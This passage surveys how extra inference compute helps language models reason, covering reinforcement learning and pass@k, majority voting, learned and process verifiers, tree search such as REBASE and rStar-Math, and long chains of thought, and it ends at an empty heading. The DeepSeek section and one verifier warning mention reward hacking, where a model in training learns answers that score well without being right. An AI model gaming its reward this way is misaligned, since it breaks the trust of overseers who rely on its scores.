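*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 120 problems from the AIME competition. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19.8 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and 66.8 per cent within 256 attempts. The base model, before this training, solved 68.3 per cent within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning made single answers more accurate but did not increase the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

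Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern across several model families. Models trained with reinforcement learning led on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

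Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 60 per cent and zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 11 to 30 per cent, but expected coverage at 128 attempts falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

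To check whether the base models were simply guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, without teaching it new ones. That is a strong claim to base on tests of open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on commercial models whose base versions are private.

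Later results mostly support the pattern, but its size varies. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found a loss even at fairly small k on MATH and on GPQA's science questions, but on a programming benchmark the trained model stayed ahead until k = 16. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the effect because it found no consistent drop, but it tested only 1, 5 and 10 attempts, and the crossover usually comes later. The loss also seems avoidable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), three common training methods fell below the base model at high k on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, but a method called BBG matched or beat the base model on both at 256 attempts.

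*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that researchers commonly blame the loss of coverage on a loss of diversity, in which the trained model keeps returning to the same few lines of reasoning. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that coverage falls. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested a hybrid that uses both the base and the trained model at every token. The hybrid did almost as well as the trained model on one attempt and reached 72.5 per cent within 256 attempts, but the paper cautions that this does not establish lost diversity as the cause.

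More varied answers raise coverage only when some of them are right on problems where the usual answers are wrong. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) selected ten deliberately varied solutions per GSM8K problem and did no better on pass@10 than ordinary sampling, though ordinary sampling already reached 92.5 per cent, which left little room for improvement. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), two ways of training a small model moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions, but neither was consistently better on pass@8 and pass@32 on the same benchmark.

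### Coverage is not the same as a usable answer

At large k, coverage is a poor measure of reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success. With 10,000 attempts, a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries counts almost as much as one it always solves.

Coverage also counts a problem as solved when nobody has yet identified which answer is correct. The smaller Llama produced at least one correct answer to 98.4 per cent of the MATH problems within 10,000 attempts, but the common methods Brown and colleagues tried for choosing a final answer were right on only about 41 per cent. Their 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite similarly includes every issue for which any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, but a developer with a newly reported bug usually has no such tests yet.

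## How is one answer chosen from many?

A system that samples many answers still has to hand in one of them. Its accuracy is therefore a product,

accuracy = coverage × conversion,

where conversion, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, is the chance of picking a correct answer when there is one to pick. For the smaller Llama on MATH, the last section's figures of 98.4 per cent coverage and about 41 per cent accuracy give a conversion of about 42 per cent. More sampling could have added at most 1.6 points of coverage, whereas perfect selection would have added 57 points of accuracy.

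### Voting

The simplest method, which needs no judge, is to sample several chains of thought and return the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called this self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected it to work because many routes lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K. A much weaker model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

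Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. This scored 74.1 per cent, no better than a plain count, because the model gave nearly all its solutions, right or wrong, about the same probability.

Suppose that a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Three votes produce a correct majority with probability

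0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

which is 64.8 per cent. Eleven votes give 75 per cent and 101 votes give 98. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer doesn't even need a majority, only more votes than any other. But if one wrong answer is likelier than the right one, every extra vote makes the mistake more certain.

A benchmark usually contains questions of both kinds. The table shows the chance that the vote is correct on each of two questions, both of which have one right answer and one wrong answer.

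| Votes | Right answer has a 70% chance | Right answer has a 45% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% | 60.5% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% | 64.4% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 57.8% |

At first the easier question gains accuracy faster than the harder one loses it, but once the easier question stops improving, the average falls towards 50 per cent. In general, with enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, which may be lower than the accuracy of a few votes or even of one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that voting on the Llama samples for MATH stays near 43 per cent as the number of samples grows. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in a pilot with eight samples per problem, where voting did best with four. The pilot had only seven problems, so the position of the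 peak means little.

Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work directly on essays or plans, because two samples are almost never identical.

### When to stop voting

Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples usually give most of the gain. The model was also more often right when more of its samples agreed, which suggests using fewer samples on questions where the samples agree early.

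The safest rule stops sampling when the remaining votes cannot change the result. With a limit of 40 votes, an answer is certain to win once it has 21, if not sooner, so a question on which the model always gives the same answer needs about half the samples. A riskier rule stops at a chosen lead. If two answers are competing and the more common one has a 60 per cent chance on each sample, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A lead of eight votes then gives odds of about 26 to 1 that the leader is the model's more common answer, whether the count is 8–0 or 20–12.

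Either rule can only identify the answer the model tends to give, which may be wrong. Stopping early also takes more time, because the program must wait for some samples to finish before deciding whether to start others. Hariri and colleagues treat stopping separately from choosing among a fixed set of samples, because a stopping rule changes how much compute the system uses and can rely only on what the system has already generated.

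### Learned verifiers

A learned verifier assesses the whole solution, whereas voting uses only its last line. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to judge whether a solution is correct. For a new question, the system samples many solutions and returns the one the verifier ranks highest, a method called best-of-n selection. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 35 per cent after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and 55 per cent with a verifier of the same size added. The method also helps small models. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 68.2 per cent on GSM8K, and 81.5 per cent with a separately trained verifier.

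A verifier trained only on final results is called an outcome reward model. Its labels are easy to produce, since a program can compare each final answer with the answer key. But, as in STaR, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labeled correct. And when a long solution is wrong, the label does not show where the error occurred, so the verifier has to learn this from many examples.

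A process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared process and outcome reward models. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

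Lightman and colleagues mostly gave the labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process model. Such a solution must contain at least one step that the model misjudged. In a smaller experiment, labels for solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels for solutions chosen at random.

The process model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.25 if one step is at 0.3 instead. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions, since thirty steps at 0.98 give only 0.55.

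The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The outcome model did slightly better than voting, but both were well behind the process model, whose lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on exams released after they had collected the training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 100 samples per problem.

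| Exam | Problems | Voting | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome model scored lower than voting on all three AP exams, which are American school exams for university credit. It scored higher only on the AMC competition, where voting did badly, probably because the most common answer was often wrong. A verifier can pick a correct solution that appears only once or twice among the samples, and the process model regularly did so on MATH problems that the generator solved only a few per cent of the time.

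The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two models learned from different solutions and the outcome model had roughly ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large process model instead of humans. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods, and Lightman and colleagues suggest that it used too few step labels to show the advantage.

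### Labelling steps automatically

Paying people to label the steps of 75,000 solutions is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate the labeling. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods that use Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd. The program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. If six of eight completions are correct after step 3 and none are after step 4, the mistake is probably in step 4.

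Labelling steps this way replaces human labour with inference compute. A ten-step solution with eight endings per step needs 80 extra completions, most of them shorter than the original. The labels are noisy, because a strong model may recover from a bad step, and on a hard problem all eight endings may fail after a correct step.

*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need the extra endings. It first trains an outcome model, which in effect estimates from an unfinished solution how likely the final answer is to be right. It then labels the first step that lowers this estimate by more than a set amount as an error. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have since extended process models to agents, where the models must judge each action by the eventual outcome, and have used formal verification tools to train step verifiers. The paper also warns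 that a process model's score is still a prediction, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

### Why an imperfect verifier limits accuracy

Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's answers are right, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers it accepts 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so only 34 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. In general, if p is the chance that an answer is right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

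share of accepted answers that are right = t × p ÷ (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

Iyengar derives how quickly a system reaches this ceiling. If it draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, then

chance of success = ceiling × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ],

where s = t × p + f × (1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer. The table uses the numbers above.

| Samples | Coverage | Chance of submitting a right answer |
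|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |

For the first few samples, the verifier's mistakes hardly matter. After about 20, extra samples barely improve accuracy, although coverage is still rising fast. Reducing f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the ceiling on accuracy to 84 per cent. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so it imposes no such ceiling. A verifier that rejects some right answers does much less harm, because the system can draw more samples until one is accepted.

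Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often incorrect programs pass a verifier on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models wrote a higher proportion of programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. On some tasks, therefore, a weaker model needs more attempts, and a pass is less reliable evidence that its program is correct.

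A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one by retrying, at any budget, if the strong model is right on its first attempt more often than the weak model is right when its program passes the tests. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o by retrying. These are 2024 models, and most of the gap came from tasks with poor tests, so the result is stronger evidence about verifiers than about any permanent difference between models.

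Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs that pass the tests. They added 1 for each correct program, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed, and let each model try up to 200 times. Even when they treated compute as free, the best limit was often fewer than 10 attempts, and it could be zero when the penalty was greater than 1. The problems that a model still hasn't passed after many attempts are mostly the hard ones, and on those a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

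Picking the answer with the highest score has a different limit on accuracy. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. If the verifier gives those scores to some unusual kind of mistake, more samples can lower accuracy. Hariri and colleagues note that several studies of best-of-n have found that more samples can do this.

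### The cost of checking

Some verifiers are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) call them generative verifiers in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. A system can use extra compute here too, by generating several written checks of each solution and combining the verdicts. But a written check may be as long as the solution. If each solution and each check takes one unit of compute, 64 units are enough for 64 solutions and a vote, 32 solutions with one check each, or 8 solutions with seven checks each.

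Comparisons that count only the solutions leave out the compute used to check them. Singhi and colleagues included it and concluded that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. Iyengar gives their fitted rule as solutions in proportion to C^0.57 and checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. Under this rule, ten times the budget gives about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

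Repeated checks help less when they repeat the same mistake. A wrong answer that fools a judge 10 per cent of the time gets past a majority of three independent checks only 3 per cent of the time, but one that fools the judge 70 per cent of the time gets past the majority 78 per cent of the time. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Extra checks make the accepted answers less reliable whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This happened on the MATH problems but not on GPQA's science questions.

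So the best division of a budget depends on the model, the verifier and the task. Iyengar's method uses a small set of questions with known answers to estimate how often the model and verifier make mistakes, then uses the success formula to choose the number of samples and checks. Across seven benchmarks it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' rule, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. But the method needs known answers, which a company may not have for its customers' questions.

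### Selection with models from 2026

Yang and colleagues published a test of selection with recent models in October 2026. They fixed the 350 tasks in their benchmark, SELF-POT, before running any model: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated phone and office apps, and 30 command-line tasks. They compared five low-cost reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) with Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each task once. They counted every call, including those to a judge, against a budget in dollars.

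In the main version for mathematics and programming, a model wrote three answers, then read all three and chose one. Yang and colleagues later applied other selection rules to the same saved answers, so the rows below the first in the table differ only in how the answer was chosen. With five models and 100 programming problems, the maximum total is 500.

| How the system chose a program | Correct submissions |
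|---|---|
| A separate single attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model judged its three programs | 376 |
| Same judge, but the first non-empty program if it gave no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passed most public examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three was correct (coverage) | 457 |

Using a judge gave worse results than writing one program, mostly because runs ended without a valid choice. This happened in 64 of the 81 cases where a correct program existed but the system failed to submit it. Falling back on the first program recovered 61 submissions without extra compute. A reader who saw only the first two rows might conclude that extra compute hurts performance on programming.

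The public examples are the sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem. Running the programs on them recovered nearly all of the coverage and, because it needed no judge, cost 12 to 49 per cent less in model calls. Part of the advantage was that this method always returned a program, but it also chose better. In the 98 cases where the three programs included both right and wrong ones, it chose a right one 94 times, compared with 78 for the fallback rule and 61 for the judge alone. A few examples are a weak test, but the ceiling on accuracy stays high when most candidates are right. At p = 0.8, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong programs still has a ceiling of 89 per cent.

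Mathematics problems have no such examples, so either a judge or a vote had to choose the answer. Of 292 sets of three answers, 209 contained a correct one. The judge with a fallback submitted a correct answer for 186 of these (89 per cent), and voting did so for 182 (87 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +4.1 points, and voting cost 12 to 21 per cent less. Using a judge to choose among three answers raised mathematics accuracy by an average of 4 points over a single attempt.

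Other uses of the budget helped little or not at all. When the models criticised and rewrote their answers, Flash went from solving 46 of the 60 mathematics problems to 48, and Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30. In the app tasks, where an action can change things permanently, the models compared plans and carried out only one. Average accuracy fell by more than 4 points, but MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 tasks, so its result is not evidence about whether comparing plans helps. No method improved the average on the command-line tasks.

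Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and chose among just three candidates, so their results are weak evidence about choosing among hundreds. Their price comparison is still useful for deciding between more samples and a better model. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems with one answer each at about 10 cents a problem, while Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 at about 18 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are roughly half as high, Flash was slightly cheaper than Opus but still solved fewer problems. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with one answer each at 1.3 cents a problem, and none of the other low-cost models matched it with any selection rule.

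## Does searching over partial reasoning beat sampling whole answers?

The selection methods in the last section choose among finished answers, so the model completes even those that went wrong in the first line. Tree search uses a verifier to drop poor solutions before they are finished. Whether this beats plain sampling depends mostly on how well the verifier judges unfinished solutions.

### Nodes, branches and values

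In a search over reasoning, a node is the question plus the steps written so far, and a branch is one possible next step, much as a node in a game tree is a position and a branch is a legal move. The designer must choose how long a step is. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, advise making steps small enough that the model can write varied candidates, but big enough that it can judge where each one leads. Their steps were one equation for a number puzzle, one word for a crossword and a short plan for a piece of writing.

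The value of a node is the chance of reaching a right answer by continuing from it. A system can estimate this by finishing the solution several times and counting the successes, by training a model to predict it, or by prompting a language model to estimate it. A process reward model instead estimates whether the steps so far are correct. For example, in the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the step 8 + 8 = 16 is correct, but no combination of 4, 7 and 16 makes 24.

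### Beam search

The simplest search works as follows:

1. The model writes several candidates for the first step.
2. A process reward model scores each one.
3. The program keeps the K best candidates, called the beam, and drops the others.
4. The model writes several next steps for each survivor, and the program returns to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A complete attempt then succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and eight attempts have a 60 per cent chance of including a correct one. With the same number of tokens, a search with K = 1 can generate eight candidates for each step and keep the best-scoring one. At least one of the eight is almost always right, so the result depends on how often the verifier picks a correct candidate.

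| Verifier picks a right step | Search ends with a right answer |
|---|---|
| always | nearly 100% |
| 98% of the time | 82% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

A verifier that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step only matches sampling here. The 60 per cent for sampling assumes that a program can check the final answers. If nothing can, search has a lower success rate to beat. A wider beam tolerates more verifier mistakes, because a right step only has to rank among the best K. Hariri and colleagues note that for pruning, the order of the scores often matters more than their accuracy. A verifier that overrates every step does no harm if it still ranks the right ones first.

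### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues had the language model score its own partial solutions. They tested this on 100 fairly hard make-24 puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. Each solution has three steps, because each equation replaces two numbers with one. GPT-4 proposed next equations for each partial solution, then rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rated each candidate three times, and the program kept the best five at each step.

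A single chain of thought solved 4 per cent of the games. The table compares the search with 100 independent attempts per game, counting a game as solved if any attempt was right.

| Method | Games solved | Tokens generated per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| 100 chains of thought | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five nodes | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

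The search generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost 57 per cent more, probably because the model had to read a new prompt for every short call. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used about 70 nodes per game and four calls per node. The 74 cents spent on the search would buy about 157 chains, but the extra chains seem unlikely to close the 25-point gap. Around 60 per cent of the chains had already failed after their first equation, and plain sampling still completed them.

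But this puzzle suits search unusually well. There are at most 36 possible first equations and 3,888 ways to play a whole game, so a short program could try them all. Yao and colleagues also chose tasks on which GPT-4 did badly without search. On 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, a simpler version of the method raised accuracy only from 86 to 90 per cent, a gain that may be due to chance.

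They also tried 20 small crosswords, using a search that follows the most promising line and backs up when the model rates a remaining clue impossible to fill. It got 60 per cent of the words right, against 16 per cent for a chain of thought, and solved four of the 20 games. But the model sometimes rejected a correct grid because it did not recognise a rare word. It treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling. With pruning turned off, the search reached the correct grid in four games, including three it had not solved within 100 steps with pruning. It also spent more steps on hopeless grids, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5 per cent.

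### REBASE against sampling with the same verifier

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, compared search with sampling over a range of compute budgets. Their method, REBASE (Reward Balanced Search), doesn't keep a fixed number of nodes. It shares out the next steps according to the process reward model's scores R, using the same softmax function that turns token scores into probabilities:

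next steps for node j = B × exp(Rⱼ/T) ÷ Σₖ exp(Rₖ/T), rounded to a whole number,

where B is the number of solutions still unfinished and T sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose four first steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. At T = 0.1, the value that Wu and colleagues used, the best gets three continuations, the second gets one and the other two get none. At T = 1 each gets one, which is just plain sampling.

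The table gives results on 500 MATH problems. In every row, the system chose the final answer by a vote, with each solution weighted by its verifier score.

| Model | Method | Solutions | Operations per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Sampling | 256 | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | Sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
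| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

With the 7-billion-parameter models, REBASE did slightly better using about a seventh of the compute. The advantage came from the harder MATH problems, and the methods were about equal on the easiest two of the five difficulty levels. On simple programming tasks, the gain shrank from 6.6 points with eight programs to 2.4 points with 64.

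These operation counts seem to leave out the verifier, since Wu and colleagues give the same figure for best-of-n, which needs a verifier, as for a plain vote, which doesn't. If their 34-billion-parameter verifier reads each token once, it uses nearly five times as much compute as a 7-billion-parameter model uses to write that token. REBASE with Llemma-7B would then take about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per problem, enough to sample some 220 solutions and take a plain vote. The comparisons in the table still hold fairly well after this correction, because both methods used the verifier. The correction casts much more doubt on Wu and colleagues' claim that a small model with REBASE beats a large one with plain voting at every budget.

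In the same study, Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget. It left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer votes to count.

### Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search doesn't have to discard a branch for good. A low value only delays further visits, so with enough compute the search can return to a step it first underrated. But it still needs values, and small models are poor at judging unfinished solutions. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), an earlier system called rStar therefore gave every unfinished solution a value of zero and scored only complete ones. A second small model received part of each solution and had to finish it, and agreement between the two models counted in the solution's favour. This avoids bad estimates, but the system has no information about a branch until it has generated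 a complete solution.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained a small model to guide the search instead. It scores steps written by another small model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each step pairs an explanation in words with Python code, which the system runs as a check (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025), though code that runs correctly can still be part of a bad plan. Guan and colleagues trained the writing model on solutions that the search had found and verified step by step. They trained the scoring model separately, to prefer better steps to worse ones instead of learning an exact score for each. They then searched again with the improved pair, for four rounds over 747,000 problems. This is expert iteration with a real tree search, much as in AlphaZero.

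Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8 per cent for the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 90.0 per cent, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. The system solved 8 of 15 problems in the AIME competition. The gain on MATH comes from both the new training and searching while answering, so it does not show how much the search alone adds.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, but abandoned it because text has a huge number of branches and there was no reliable value model. The number of branches depends largely on the size of a step. A Go player has at most 362 moves, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs of next tokens. Most of those pairs are nonsense, and branching on whole steps, as REBASE and rStar-Math do, avoids much of the problem. The lack of a reliable value model is harder to get around.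 As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains, without a good value model the search can't produce better training examples, so the cycle of improvement never starts.

Process reward models failed for related reasons. In general reasoning, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. It also expected the model in training to find answers that score well without being right, known as reward hacking. Retraining the verifier to keep up with the model would have taken more compute and complicated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives some evidence for the concern about reward hacking from a different part of training, where learned reward models judged how helpful R1's answers were. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

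This evidence comes from one company's early attempts, and it concerns training more than answering. A model in training has thousands of updates to find a verifier's weak points, while a search over 32 solutions has far fewer chances. rStar-Math shows that the cycle can work in at least one domain. Its task was easier than DeepSeek's because it covered only mathematics problems, used code that a program could run, and treated whole steps as branches.

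### Steps that a program can check

Hariri and colleagues call a check on partial solutions sound if it rejects only those that no continuation could turn into a correct solution. Pruning is safe only with a sound check, which learned verifiers generally do not provide. Formal proof comes closest to providing one. A proof assistant, which checks proofs written in a formal language, rejects an invalid step immediately, so a search can discard that step without risk.

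Even with a proof assistant checking each step, the search needs value estimates. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a model might propose proving that n² and n are both even. The proof assistant accepts this step because the sum of two even numbers is even. But the new goal is false when n is 1, so everything the search does beneath that node is wasted. A wrong value can waste compute or make the search miss a proof, but it can't produce a wrong result, because the proof assistant still checks the finished proof. DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking therefore mostly disappears, but its difficulty in training a good value model remains.

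### Has long reasoning made external search unnecessary?

In competition mathematics, a model can do as well without external search. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's long solutions, averaged 55.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. rStar-Math, using tree search with a model of the same size, solved 53.3 per cent of 15 AIME problems. The comparison is rough, because the student learned from a far larger model and rStar-Math had no such teacher. Still, it suggests that training can teach a model to get much of the benefit of search through its own written reasoning.

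A single long text also gives the model information about why its earlier attempts failed, which separate branches lack. If a model can correct its own mistakes, a wrong step no longer ruins the answer. A verifier that prunes at the first error might throw away a solution the model would have repaired, so the example of ten fragile steps overstates how much step-by-step pruning can help a reasoning model.

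Sampling whole answers still helps a model that already reasons in one long chain, though. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that R1-Zero scores 77.9 per cent on AIME with one attempt (the first version reported 71.0) and 86.7 per cent with voting over 16 attempts. Showing that tree search does better would require testing both methods on the same reasoning model with the same compute budget, including the verifier's compute. Yao, Wu and their colleagues tested models that write short solutions, and rStar-Math's comparison with o1-preview used two different models.

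Search may prove more useful in training than in answering. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into the reinforcement learning of a reasoning model. Each node in the tree is a reasoning step, and the search picks the next node from all the open ones, whereas the standard method starts from the question each time and works down. If this kind of training works at scale, developers would run the search while training the model, and it would not have to be repeated for every question.

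## Does longer thinking make answers better?

If a reasoning model searches within one long chain of thought, a longer chain should give it more chances to find the answer and correct mistakes, and often it does. But charts of accuracy against length can make it hard to separate the effect of reasoning longer on the same problem from differences in how much the model writes on easier and harder problems.

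### Hard problems and long answers

Models write more on harder problems. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 845 tokens on elementary-school word problems, 1,056 on GSM8K and 2,704 on 500 MATH problems. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that, on difficult mathematics, models also write more and switch between approaches more often when their answers are wrong.

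Neither pattern shows whether length helps. If thinking for twice as long raised accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent on easy problems and from 30 to 40 per cent on hard ones, a chart of accuracy against length would still slope downwards, because the hard problems get longer answers.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but an answer may still be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to repair it. The cleanest test is to vary something the experimenter controls, such as a token budget, and compare accuracy on the same questions.

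### Repeated solutions to easy problems

Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" It reached the answer within 39 tokens, then wrote another 862. It worked out the sum 13 times in all, sometimes using binary or Roman numerals. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

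The table compares R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, on the three test sets.

| Test set | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school problems (ASDiv) | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 |
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

R1 writes about five times as many tokens on every set, and scores 1.5, 3.8 and 21 points higher. R1 is also a much larger model, so long reasoning explains only part of the difference. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), most models tested without thinking scored above 90 per cent on the simple questions and below 20 per cent on the hard ones, so nearly all the room for improvement is on the hard questions.

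In more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right, and it generally took up less than 60 per cent of the text. In the rest, up to 8 per cent, a later solution was the first to be right. Chen and colleagues count everything after the first right answer as inefficient. That is a little harsh, because a model has no answer key and the later solutions are its only check, though a poor one, since they often repeated an earlier method. When Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ on versions of its own solutions without the redundant parts, it used 48.6 per cent fewer tokens on the MATH problems and kept its accuracy.

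This tendency varies between developers' models. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* reports that the AI company Nous Research found that models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen use up to ten times as many tokens as OpenAI's and xAI's on simple knowledge questions.

### Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

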